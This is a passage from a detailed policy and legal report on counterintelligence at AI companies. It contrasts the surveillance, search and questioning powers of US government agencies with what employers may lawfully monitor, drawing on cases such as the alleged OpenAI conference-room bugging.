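# What private AI companies can and cannot do in counterintelligence

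## What counterintelligence means for a government and for a company

Counterintelligence is the work of identifying, understanding and stopping spying, sabotage or recruitment by foreign intelligence services or people acting for them. For most of the twentieth century, it was a job for governments and the defence contractors who held government secrets. Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence now do it too. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build two of the leading families of AI models, and Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, all hire counterintelligence staff. These staff lack a state's powers to wiretap suspects, compel testimony or run agents abroad, and they have no automatic right to read classified reports. But they have detailed records of what happens on their company's systems and premises, which the government usually cannot see unless the company agrees or a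 court orders it.

The standard American definition of counterintelligence comes from *Executive Order 12333* (1981), the presidential order that governs the country's intelligence agencies. Section 3.5(a), as amended in 2008, defines it as gathering information and taking action to "identify, deceive, exploit, disrupt, or protect against" espionage, other intelligence activities, sabotage and assassination carried out for a foreign power, organisation or person. The definition also covers international terrorism.

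So whether an act is a counterintelligence matter depends on who is behind it, not how they carry it out. A laptop missing from an engineer's car is a matter for the police if a thief wanted to sell it, and for counterintelligence if a foreign service wanted what was on it. At first, nobody can tell which. The five verbs also apply unevenly to states and companies. A company can protect itself, can often identify a suspect, and can disrupt an operation by cutting off someone's access. It can also deceive in a limited way, by planting a decoy file and seeing who opens it. Exploiting a foreign operation, for instance by turning the other side's agent and feeding back false material for years, is in practice work for a government.

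Several company departments already do work that overlaps with counterintelligence. Guidance for technology start-ups on the *National Counterintelligence and Security Center* page of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) lists seven routes that hostile actors use: insiders, hacking, physical entry, staff travel, investment, foreign laws that bind overseas offices, and suppliers. Cybersecurity staff defend computers against all attackers, including criminals, which fully covers one of the seven routes and partly covers a few others. Corporate security staff guard buildings, executives and travellers. An insider-risk team looks for harmful conduct by people with authorised access, and most of what it finds has nothing to do with a foreign state. The warning signs in the ODNI guidance include debt, drinking, quarrels at work and falling performance, which fit an unhappy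 employee better than a careful spy. Trade-secret litigation starts after the loss, needs a defendant within a court's jurisdiction, and ends in damages or an injunction. The same guidance treats non-disclosure agreements as a deterrent and a fallback, unlikely to stop someone who means harm. Counterintelligence uses the findings of all these departments to work out whether a foreign state is behind an event and what it wants.

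Governments and companies want different things once they have found a spy. Baker (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, drew on his time as general counsel of the FBI to explain that officials can succeed even if nobody goes to prison. They can recruit the spy as a double agent, deport foreigners, expel diplomats, support sanctions, expose the operation publicly or warn its targets. They also have to choose whether, when and how to step in, because a hasty arrest may give away a source or a technique that took years to build. An agency may therefore leave a known spy in place for a time to learn who gives the orders, what they ask for and who else works for them. The FBI spent years watching a network of Russian officers living in America under false identities before it made arrests in 2010.

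A company has much less reason than a government to wait before acting against a suspect. Each day the suspect keeps access to valuable files is another chance for them to be stolen, and the company bears that loss while the government gains most of the knowledge. The company's managers also answer to shareholders, customers and staff, some of whom may be innocent colleagues of the suspect. Under the ODNI guidance, the aim is to find the assets that matter most, then reduce the risk to a level the company finds acceptable. The two sides' interests partly overlap, since the FBI counts protecting the nation's advanced technology among its own goals, and a company that learns how a foreign service approached one engineer can warn the others. But dismissing the engineer closes the company's case, while in Baker's view the government still faces a hostile service that will try again.

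### The American agencies

The FBI leads counterintelligence inside the United States and is the agency a company is most likely to deal with. Under the executive order, the FBI director coordinates this work at home and the CIA director coordinates it abroad. *Failure to Protect* (2026), a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee report sharply critical of the Trump administration, reports that the FBI and the Justice Department have together lost more than 15,000 employees. That total covers many kinds of work, so it doesn't show how many counterintelligence agents have left.

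The Director of National Intelligence heads the US intelligence community and advises the president. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, reported that the acting director, Bill Pulte, announced a 30% cut to the office's staff in July 2026, just before the Senate voted on his successor, Jay Clayton. By late November, Clayton also held AI duties and was taking on the White House cyber office for an interim period, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*.

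The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of the director's office, coordinates counterintelligence across the government, writes the national strategy and runs outreach to companies and universities. Its future has been in doubt for more than a year. Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025) described a plan to reduce or close it. The House version of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* proposed a new National Counterintelligence Center, while a rival Senate bill would have moved the existing center to the FBI. In September 2026, the center's website still listed it as part of the director's office, with the same strategy and outreach duties.

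The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, set up an AI Security Center in 2023. The announcement, quoted in Schneier's *NSA AI Security Center*, followed an NSA study that had named the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge. The agency's web page now calls the center NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*. Its published tasks are finding weaknesses in AI systems, working with industry and promoting good practice, mainly for national security systems and defence suppliers, and do not include catching spies on a company's staff. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency planned a reorganization with five mission centers, with work due to begin in October.

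The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, investigates people who need a security clearance, which is the government's decision that a particular person may receive classified information. It also oversees contractors that hold classified material. An AI company therefore deals with the agency through its classified contracts. The agency does not vet an engineer who handles the company's most valuable commercial model but nothing classified.

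None of these bodies is specifically responsible for AI companies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reported in July that the White House had told national security agencies to help safeguard advanced American AI, but had not created a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it had ordered for quantum technology. Military investigators also advise some companies, though *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that some executives called that help one-sided.

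### What a spy would want from an AI company

The most obvious target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying for the research and computing that produced it. Stolen weights lose value, however, because a better model usually follows within months. Knowledge of training methods may stay valuable longer. It includes how the company selects its data, which experiments failed, and how it keeps a very large training run from going wrong. Much of this is in researchers' heads and notes, so a foreign intelligence service may be as interested in recruiting a researcher as in stealing files.

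A company's business plans are also valuable to spies. Release dates, chip orders and research priorities would help a rival government decide where to invest. Details of the company's dealings with its customers would help too, and those with the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies could reveal what those agencies need and what they cannot yet do. Baker expected states to corrupt each other's AI as well as steal it, and someone with access to training data could try to alter how a model behaves.

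There is good evidence that Chinese companies want American AI models. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency jointly warned that Chinese AI companies were running "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American ones (NSA 2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It can work through ordinary customer accounts, so the warning doesn't show that anyone has recruited an employee.

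Private firms have held military secrets, such as aircraft designs, for decades, but under government contracts with classification rules and cleared staff. The leading AI companies developed their models as commercial products. Value alone does not make the models' weights classified, and the people who work on them generally need no clearance. Frank Cilluffo, a former White House homeland security official, told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service, would now be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a former national security advisor, told the same hearing that counterterrorism work after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms. Both were arguing for a larger government effort, and Defense One's report of their testimony cites no new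 case of theft from an AI company. Still, they describe a clear incentive, since stealing research saves a rival the cost and time of doing it.

### Tasked operations and self-motivated insiders

An employee who takes secrets may be part of a tasked operation, in which an intelligence service chooses the target and a handler tells the source what to get, how to send it and when to stop. Contact often runs through an intermediary, such as a recruiter, consultant, investor or friend, and the employee may not know who the intermediary is working for. In Baker's words, such services "recruit, co-opt or dupe" the people they use, so a source may never have meant to help a foreign state.

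Consider a hypothetical case of this kind. A chip company's chief executive admits an affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy, and later loses his post. US officials reportedly believe the Ministry of State Security recruited her, and surveillance reportedly showed her passing information to Beijing. China denies any espionage. The company's board opens an investigation but does not think company secrets were compromised.

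A self-motivated insider decides to take secrets without being recruited. The motive may be money, ambition or a grudge. For example, an engineer might copy design files before resigning, found a company abroad and only then apply for state funding. A foreign government may end up with the technology, but no intelligence officer selected the engineer, and investigators have no handler to find.

A theft that an insider starts alone can become a foreign intelligence operation. The insider may look for a buyer and find an intelligence service, which then starts giving instructions. Contact with a foreign figure doesn't establish who first had the idea. When an OpenAI engineer was accused in October 2026 of planting a listening device in a conference room, the Justice Department alleged that he had been communicating with a member of the Saudi royal family, but either of them could have proposed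 it.

A self-motivated insider and one tasked by an intelligence service can look identical to the company at first. Either might, for example, download a large amount of data at an odd hour. A self-motivated insider may leave most of the evidence in the company's own records, such as logins, file access and badge scans. A tasked operation also involves payments, private messages and meetings, most of which the company cannot see.

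### How far companies have built the function

Reuters compiled hiring counts from Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, and Ma reported them in mid-November 2026. Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence functions so far that year, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine in 2025, and Nvidia had hired 16. Most salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000.

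Companies have also recruited former intelligence officials as directors and advisers. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Anthropic's national security advisory council, formed in 2025, includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, the NSA's former cybersecurity director. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation that found similar recruitment at lower levels. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and since August 2025 its corporate security has been run by Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff. One reason, according to the company's stock-market filing, is that people have sought jobs there under false identities, and it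 expects more to try.

The Revelio figures are good evidence that hiring is rising. Hiring at Anthropic and OpenAI had more than doubled with weeks left in the year. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security consultancy, told Reuters that demand exceeds the supply of experienced people.

Job adverts and counts of hires are limited evidence of a company's counterintelligence work. Ma's article does not define what makes a role counterintelligence, and the current adverts it cites are for quite different jobs, including an investigator at OpenAI, a threat-intelligence engineer at Anthropic, and an intelligence officer in Taiwan for ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Counts of hires also do not account for people who have quit, so they do not give the size of a team. Companies may also hire former intelligence officers for reasons other than catching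 spies. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026), on the AI sector's rush to hire them, links the hiring to contracts that AI firms hope to win from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

The numbers also don't show whether anyone listens to the new staff. Nvidia made its 16 hires in the same year its chief executive's relationship became a scandal. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time a security professional raises concerns, an executive may be too emotionally invested to hear them. A company title also carries no legal authority. Mahairas can bring the FBI's methods and many contacts to OpenAI, but not the bureau's power to seek a wiretap order.

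## What only the government may do

Unless an exception applies, eavesdropping on other people's private calls and messages is a federal crime under section 2511 of the U.S. Code's *Wire and Electronic Communications Interception and Interception of Oral Communications* (2024), a chapter better known as Title III. Employers can monitor their own systems to some extent, but only the government can get a court order to tap a suspect's personal phone.

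### Listening to private communications

A criminal wiretap requires a suspected offence listed in the U.S. Code's *Authorization for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*. The list includes espionage, sabotage, trade-secret theft, serious computer crime and breaches of export controls, so investigators can wiretap a self-motivated insider even if no foreign state is involved.

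Before investigators can tap phone calls or bug conversations, a senior Justice Department official must approve their application for a court order. A federal judge then needs probable cause to believe that a particular person is committing a crime listed in the wiretap law and that the surveillance will pick up communications about it. Investigators must also show that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the judge can extend it.

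Federal judges authorised 873 wiretaps in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Federal wiretaps cost an average of about $99,000 each. Agents encountered encryption in 296 of them and could not break it in 269 of those, so wiretaps often fail to reveal what people said. Drug cases dominate the report, so these figures may not be typical of spy cases, but a careful spy is at least as likely as a drug trafficker to use an encrypted app.

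Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the government can separately seek approval for foreign intelligence surveillance by applying in secret to a special court of 11 federal judges. The government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses, or is about to use, the phone, account or place in question, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)* (2024). An agent could be a foreign intelligence officer or an American who knowingly gathers secrets for a foreign power. FISA therefore suits cases of spying directed by a foreign power. It does not cover an engineer who steals files alone, unless evidence emerges that the engineer is working for a foreign power.

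FISA surveillance need not lead to a trial. It must have obtaining foreign intelligence as a "significant purpose", and the appeals court for FISA cases has held that the government passes this test if it has a realistic option other than prosecution. In a criminal case, a judge normally notifies the target after the wiretap ends, but according to Baker, the government can usually watch people under FISA without ever having to tell them. In 2025, it gave notice in only six criminal proceedings that it intended to use FISA material.

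That figure comes from ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), which also counts 278 FISA orders based on probable cause in 2025, covering about 606 targets. Only 49 were US persons, a category that includes American citizens and permanent residents. The totals include terrorism cases, so the number of suspected spies is smaller. The court sometimes rejects applications. In January 2025 it refused to let the FBI use a classified technique because the government had not shown that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places or accounts it wanted to monitor.

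### Section 702 and collection abroad

Section 702 of FISA let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence described the kinds of intelligence they wanted, and a court reviewed their procedures once a year. The agencies then picked individual targets and required American communications companies to help collect the messages. A target had to be a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believed to be outside the United States, and the collection had to be likely to produce foreign intelligence.

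Agencies could use Section 702 to target an officer of China's Ministry of State Security and find the officer's emails to an engineer in San Francisco. They might then learn of an approach before the engineer's company did. They could not use Section 702 to target the engineer, whatever the engineer's nationality.

Congress let Section 702 expire on June 12, 2026. Existing court authorisations stay in force until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that this will happen on March 17, 2027. Supporters want to renew the law before the new Congress sits in January. One plan is to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless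 Spying*. Opponents led by Senator Ron Wyden want major reforms first, and privacy advocates have long sought a warrant requirement.

If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual FISA order for each target of this kind of surveillance. It had 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, so individual orders could replace only a small part of the programme. The NSA can still intercept foreigners' communications outside the United States under Executive Order 12333 without a court order, but it cannot use the executive order to make American email providers hand over messages.

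The expiry also removed the sections of FISA that required a court order to spy on Americans abroad. The main remaining safeguard for an American engineer at a conference overseas is the executive order, which requires the attorney general to find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

Other countries divide these powers differently. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, a minister issues interception warrants and a judicial commissioner must approve them. Prosecutors there generally cannot use the intercepted material as evidence.

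### Searches, records and arrest

Agents normally need a warrant to search a home, and a judge must first find probable cause that evidence of a crime is there. A warrant can let them take phones, notebooks and storage drives, or get the contents of a private email account from its provider. A home search usually alerts the suspect, because agents leave a copy of the warrant and a list of what they took. FISA allows secret physical searches under the same probable-cause test as its surveillance orders.

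A grand jury is a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring serious federal charges. Prosecutors can use its subpoenas to demand documents such as bank statements, travel bookings or a company's access logs. They do not need probable cause or a judge's approval in advance. A recipient can ask a court to block the demand, but must show that there is no reasonable possibility that the material is relevant. The subpoena must serve a criminal investigation, so prosecutors cannot use it just to collect information for an intelligence agency.

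With a national security letter, the FBI can demand certain records without going to a judge. The records must be relevant to a counterintelligence or counterterrorism investigation. The FBI can use letters to learn whom a suspect called and when, where the suspect banks, and how money moved through the accounts, but not what anyone said on a call. It can get full credit reports by letter only in terrorism cases. The FBI issued 8,865 letters in 2025, containing 29,203 separate requests, according to ODNI. It can also forbid the recipient to reveal a letter if disclosure could cause specified harms, such as damage to the investigation, though the recipient can challenge the order in court.

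Bank and phone records cover much of what a company cannot see in a tasked operation. The company's own logs may show that an engineer copied 2,000 files on a Sunday. Bank records could show that the engineer received $40,000 the following week, and phone records could show calls to the person who sent it.

Customs officers can search luggage at the border without a warrant or any suspicion. Under Customs and Border Protection policy, they can also look through a phone or laptop by hand without suspicion. To connect equipment that copies or analyses the device's contents, they need a supervisor's approval and either reasonable suspicion or a national security concern. Federal courts disagree about whether the Constitution requires more. If a suspect is about to fly out with a company laptop, a border search may be the last chance to find the files.

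An arrest requires probable cause that the person has committed a crime. It can stop a suspect from boarding a plane and lets agents seize the suspect's phone, though they generally need a warrant to search it. The power to arrest is much weaker once the suspect has left the country. The United States can ask other countries to arrest and extradite people, but it has no extradition treaty with China or Russia.

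### Questioning suspects and witnesses

When FBI agents knock on an engineer's door, the engineer can refuse to talk, ask for a lawyer or end the conversation at any point. But under section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, it is a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a false statement to the federal government about something that matters to its work. The speaker need not be under oath, and a false "no" can be enough. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison.

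A false-statement charge is useful when spying is hard to prove. Suppose an engineer denies meeting a consultant, but agents already have photographs of the two at dinner. Prosecutors may be able to prove the lie without showing what the engineer handed over. They still have to show that the lie was material, meaning it could have influenced an official decision. In 2024, a federal appeals court threw out the false-statement conviction of Feng Tao, a University of Kansas chemist who had not disclosed his links to a Chinese university. The court found too little evidence that the omission could have affected any federal funding decision.

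A grand jury can compel testimony. A witness who ignores its subpoena risks jail for contempt, and one who lies under oath risks a perjury charge. The Fifth Amendment lets witnesses refuse to give answers that might incriminate them, but prosecutors can overcome the refusal by obtaining an immunity order. The witness must then answer, and the government cannot use the testimony, or any leads it produces, to prosecute the witness, except for lying in that testimony. Immunity makes most sense for an intermediary or a minor participant who can identify the person in charge.

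Prosecutors can also bargain after they file charges. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow for more than two decades, pleaded guilty in 2001 and agreed to tell investigators what he had given away. In return, prosecutors did not seek the death penalty. Such a confession can matter more to the victim of a theft than the conviction, since it may be the only way to learn how much was stolen.

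### Informants, undercover officers and foreign partners

Some of the government's most useful powers depend less on statutes than on money, trained people and long relationships. The FBI, for example, suspected the wrong man, CIA officer Brian Kelley, for years before it identified Hanssen. In 2000 it paid a former Russian intelligence officer about $7 million for material from the KGB's file on Hanssen, including a recording of his voice and a plastic bag with his fingerprints on it. Baker argues that good counterintelligence depends on taking risks to recruit sources like this inside hostile services and on foreign soil.

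The FBI can pay people who are not spies themselves, such as a suspect's friend or business partner, to report on conversations, and federal law allows these informants to record them. The FBI can also send in an undercover agent. In 2020, Jonathan Toebbe, a US Navy nuclear engineer, mailed a package of submarine secrets to a foreign government and offered to sell more. That government passed the package to the FBI. An undercover agent posed as a representative of that country, paid Toebbe $100,000 in cryptocurrency and collected memory cards that he had hidden at agreed spots, including one card inside a peanut butter sandwich. Agents arrested him and his wife in October 2021.

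Toebbe chose his own buyer and posted a letter that would not have shown up on the Navy's computers. The FBI learned of it because a friendly government decided to help. The case also shows how an undercover operation can test whether someone intends to sell secrets. Agents must be careful not to create the crime, because entrapment is a defence if the government induced someone to commit an offence they were not already disposed to commit.

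A double agent is someone whom a foreign service thinks it controls but who works for the other side. An engineer who reports a suspicious approach might agree to continue the contact under FBI direction. The FBI could then learn from the foreign handler's questions what the service wants and already knows. To keep the handler's trust, the engineer must usually supply some genuine information, and officials have to decide what can be given away without too much harm to the country. The work can last for years and may put the engineer in danger, especially on trips abroad.

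The CIA runs agents in other countries, and American agencies exchange intelligence with allied services, most closely with those of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An allied service may know that the "consultant" who contacted an engineer in California also approached a chip designer in Europe under the same name.

Officials can also check a name, phone number or email address against classified records. A match could turn a mildly odd LinkedIn message into a serious lead. The lack of a match means little, since a competent service will use someone the Americans do not know. To search the raw Section 702 data for a US person, an FBI employee needs a written justification and approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The FBI used 7,413 search terms for US persons in 2025. A company cannot run these checks itself, and secrecy rules limit what officials can tell it about the results.

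### Limits on the government

The FBI needs grounds for suspicion before it can use some of these methods. Its *Domestic Investigations and Operations Guide* (2016) divides its work into three stages. An assessment requires an authorised purpose but no particular evidence of wrongdoing. During one, agents can interview people, search existing records, use informants and follow someone in public. A preliminary investigation requires information or an allegation of a possible crime or threat to national security, and allows agents to use national security letters and undercover operations. A full investigation requires specific facts that reasonably indicate such a crime or threat. Agents can seek a wiretap, a FISA surveillance order or a warrant to search a home only at this stage.

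A company's report that an engineer downloaded an unusual number of files might justify an assessment or a preliminary investigation. It would rarely be enough for a wiretap, because engineers download files for many innocent reasons.

Civil liberties advocates think the first stage, called an assessment, is too easy to start. They objected in The Intercept's *Based on a Vague Tip the Feds Can Surveil Anyone* (2017) that the FBI could collect and keep large amounts of information even when it found nothing. The FBI replied that assessments are a sensible way to check tips and that it usually closes them quickly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since counted about 127,000 assessments opened from 2018 to 2024, covering all federal crimes and security threats. GAO's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026) also found that the FBI undercounts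 breaches of its own rules because it relies on staff to report themselves and doesn't audit often enough, which weakens the FBI's assurance that oversight limits assessments.

Agents may not investigate someone solely because of their race, religion or national origin, or for activities that the First Amendment protects, such as joining a political group or criticising American policy. So an engineer's Chinese birth and attendance at a Chinese cultural association would not justify an investigation, though a secret payment from a Chinese official might. These rules grew partly out of abuses, including the FBI's surveillance of Martin Luther King Jr.

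FISA gives US persons extra protection. To treat one as a foreign agent for spying, the government generally has to show that the person knowingly gathers intelligence for a foreign power in a way that may break criminal law. An engineer on a temporary work visa is not a US person, so the test can be easier to meet. But the engineer still has constitutional rights while in the United States, and the government still needs a court order to tap the engineer's phone.

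An American corporation normally counts as a US person. Intelligence reports therefore usually replace its name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person", and an official who wants the name must show a need to know it. The NSA revealed 24,487 such identities in 2025 at other agencies' request, nearly twice as many as in 2024. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers trying to break into critical infrastructure.

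For AI companies, the most important practical limit is that the government lacks routine access to their internal telemetry. Agents normally need the company's consent, a grand jury subpoena, a warrant or a surveillance order to see it. FISA's special power to demand business records is little help because part of the law expired in March 2020, and in newer cases the government can generally use that power only against transport carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms.

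A company's logs may contain the evidence that would justify a warrant, but FBI agents may have no reason to ask for them until someone at the company notices a problem. The FBI also has too many possible targets to watch. Baker writes that counterintelligence officers have to choose what to protect, and that "too often, the adversaries will win."

### Summary of government powers

| Power | Legal or practical basis | What the government needs | What it can reveal or do |
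|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal wiretap | Title III | Probable cause of a listed crime, and a need that ordinary methods cannot meet | Private calls and messages, unless encryption hides them |
| FISA surveillance or search | FISA Titles I and III | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | Secret contact with a foreign service; hidden documents or equipment |
| Collection on foreigners abroad | Section 702 (expired June 2026; existing authorisation runs to March 2027) | Annual court approval of procedures; a foreign target abroad who is likely to have foreign intelligence | A foreign officer's messages, including those to Americans |
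| Search warrant | Fourth Amendment and federal criminal rules | Probable cause that evidence of a crime is in a particular place | Contents of homes, devices and private accounts |
| Grand jury subpoena | Federal criminal rules | Possible relevance to a criminal investigation | Documents and sworn testimony |
| National security letter | Several federal statutes | Relevance to a national security investigation | Phone, email and financial records, but not the contents of messages |
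| Border search | Customs law and the border exception to the warrant rule | Often no suspicion; more for detailed searches of devices | Files, papers and equipment a traveller is carrying |
| Arrest | Fourth Amendment and federal statutes | Probable cause that the person committed a crime | Stops flight and further theft |
| FBI interview | Voluntary; section 1001 makes lying a crime | The person's willingness to talk | Explanations, admissions or provable lies |
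| Immunity or plea deal | Federal immunity statute; prosecutors' discretion | An immunity order from a judge, or an agreement with the defendant | Names of others involved and details of what they took |
| Informants, undercover officers and double agents | Justice Department and FBI rules | An authorised purpose and internal approval, with stricter rules for riskier operations | A suspect's intentions and a foreign service's instructions |
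| Collection overseas and allied exchange | Executive Order 12333 and agreements with allies | An intelligence need; extra approval to target US persons | Plans, identities and operations in other countries |
| Check of classified records | Agency rules, and court-approved procedures for Section 702 data | An official purpose; extra approval for some searches about US persons | Known links to a foreign service |

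## What a company may monitor, search and ask

An AI company can read an engineer's work email, copy everything on a company laptop and search a desk without asking a judge. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so it does not apply to a search that a company carries out on its own account. If FBI agents ask for the search, however, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. Employers must still comply with various wiretap, computer-crime, employment and privacy laws, and much depends on who owns the system and what the employee has agreed to.

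### Messages on company systems

Title III, often called the Wiretap Act, covers messages in transit. The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) allows staff of a communication service provider to intercept messages in the normal course of their work if this is necessary to run the service or to protect the provider's "rights or property". A company that runs its own email system can rely on this exception to look for stolen files in outgoing mail.

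Employers can also rely on consent. Under federal law, the consent of one party to a conversation is enough, unless the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Companies usually get consent by having staff accept a monitoring policy and by showing a notice at login.

Consent covers only what the employee agreed to. Carmie Watkins, a saleswoman, worked for a company that had told staff it monitored sales calls. Her supervisor listened to a call in which she and a friend discussed a job interview. In 1983, a federal appeals court held that by accepting the company's policy, she had not consented to someone listening to a private call. A company that breaks the Wiretap Act can be fined up to $500,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*, and sued by the people it overheard.

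The exception for service providers does not cover speech in a room. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room, is charged under the Wiretap Act's ban on bugging devices, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026). A company that hid its own microphone to catch a suspect could violate the same ban, unless someone in the conversation had agreed to the recording.

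The main federal law on stored messages is the Stored Communications Act (*Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* in the U.S. Code). It bans unauthorised access to them but exempts access that the service's provider authorises. In 2003, a federal appeals court applied this exemption to Nationwide, an insurer that had searched its own server for an agent's email because it suspected him of dealing with competitors.

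The exemption does not cover an employee's private accounts, even when the employee has opened them on a work computer. In 2008, a federal court in New York ruled against a fitness company that had found a former employee's Hotmail password saved on its computer and used it to read his messages. The company had warned staff not to expect privacy on its equipment, but the messages were on Microsoft's servers.

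Many companies rent their email and chat systems from an outside provider, under a contract that usually lets the company's administrators export staff messages. Some AI tools have similar terms. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), for example, allows the administrators of a business account to read what its users type into ChatGPT.

### Devices, offices, cameras and badges

A clear monitoring policy gives a company wide access to the devices it owns. A California appeals court held in 2002 that an executive had no reasonable expectation of privacy in a company computer he kept at home, because he had signed a policy that allowed monitoring. Employees' messages to their own lawyers need more care. Another California court held in 2011 that an employee's emails to her lawyer were not legally confidential because she had sent them from her work account. But New Jersey's highest court had earlier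 protected the messages of an employee who used private webmail on a company laptop, and it faulted the company's lawyers for reading them.

A personal phone belongs to the employee, so the company needs permission to examine it. The company can refuse to put work email on any phone without management software. This software typically lets the company erase its own data and see the phone's settings, but not read private texts.

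Employers can generally search desks and offices, especially if they have said that they might. That right is weaker when the search involves personal belongings or an employee's own lock. A Texas appeals court held in 1984 that a shop worker had a legitimate expectation of privacy in a company locker because she had secured it with her own lock, with her employer's knowledge. Bags get similar protection, though a quick look may be justified if one is left unattended. Gioino reported in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026) that OpenAI's security staff opened a bag Alfozan had left in a printer room and found his wallet, his ID and a second recording board.

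Companies can put cameras in corridors, entrances and server rooms, but California bans them in toilets, locker rooms and changing rooms unless a court orders otherwise. A hidden camera in an office is harder to justify. In a 2009 case, a children's home near Los Angeles had hidden one in an office shared by two women, hoping to catch whoever was using a computer there to view pornography at night. California's Supreme Court agreed that the home had intruded on the women's privacy, but ruled against them because the home had a serious reason, few people could see the pictures and the camera ran only after the women had left for the day. A company that limited a hidden camera in the same way would have a good defence, but its defence would be much weaker if it filmed a suspect's office all day for months.

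Badge records raise fewer legal problems, because staff know that the doors log their cards. The rules for fingerprint and face readers can be stricter. Illinois, for example, requires a company to get written permission before it collects fingerprint or face data.

### What internal telemetry contains and misses

A well-equipped company can reconstruct much of an employee's working day from the data its own systems record. It can also decrypt web traffic on its own laptops, though many companies exempt banking and medical sites. The table lists the main kinds of record.

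| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Login and device logs | Which account signed in, from where and on which machine; programs run; USB drives attached | A phone photographing the screen; another person using the account |
| Code repositories and file stores | Which files an account opened, copied or deleted | Why the person wanted them; what a researcher remembers |
| Network logs | Large uploads and unusual destinations | Personal devices on home or mobile networks |
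| Work email, chat and calendars | Contacts, meetings and attached files | Private email and encrypted messaging apps |
| Internal AI tools | Questions an employee asked, and documents the tool retrieved | Questions to another company's chatbot |
| Badge scans | When a card opened a door | Who was carrying the card; anyone who followed through the door |
| Cameras | Who was in a corridor and what they carried | Rooms without cameras; what people said |
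| Staff, travel and expense records | Leave, business trips and declared outside work | Private trips, debts, gifts and payments |

Each record describes an account, a card or a machine, and the company has to work out who was using it. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets, had a colleague scan his badge at the office while Ding was in China.

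The OpenAI case shows how much these records can reveal. According to Gioino's account of the court documents, Alfozan had asked an internal productivity tool which meeting rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met. Cameras put him near the executive conference room on 10 days in September. But office workers normally ask about meeting rooms, and his question probably looked suspicious only after staff had found the recorder. The room had no camera when the recorder was put there. OpenAI copied the recorder's memory card but could not recover or decrypt any of the files.

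None of this establishes who Alfozan meant the recordings for, if he made them. His lawyer argued in November that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. A judge then allowed his release on a $1 million bond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

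A company has few ways to look beyond its own records. It can ask an employee for bank statements, but it cannot demand them from the bank, and tricking the bank into handing them over is a federal crime. It has no right to records from the employee's home internet provider. It can read public posts and court filings, and a licensed investigator can watch someone in a public place. In California, the investigator cannot put a tracking device on the person's car without the car owner's consent.

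### Hacking back, secret recordings and private accounts

Suppose a company's logs show an engineer's laptop sending model weights to a rented server abroad, and the laptop also holds the server's password. If the company logged in to delete the files, it would probably break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Owning the stolen files does not authorise the company to enter the server. The Act exempts lawful investigations by police and intelligence agencies, but not those by victims. A bill to let companies carry out limited counterattacks was first introduced in Congress in 2017 but did not become law.

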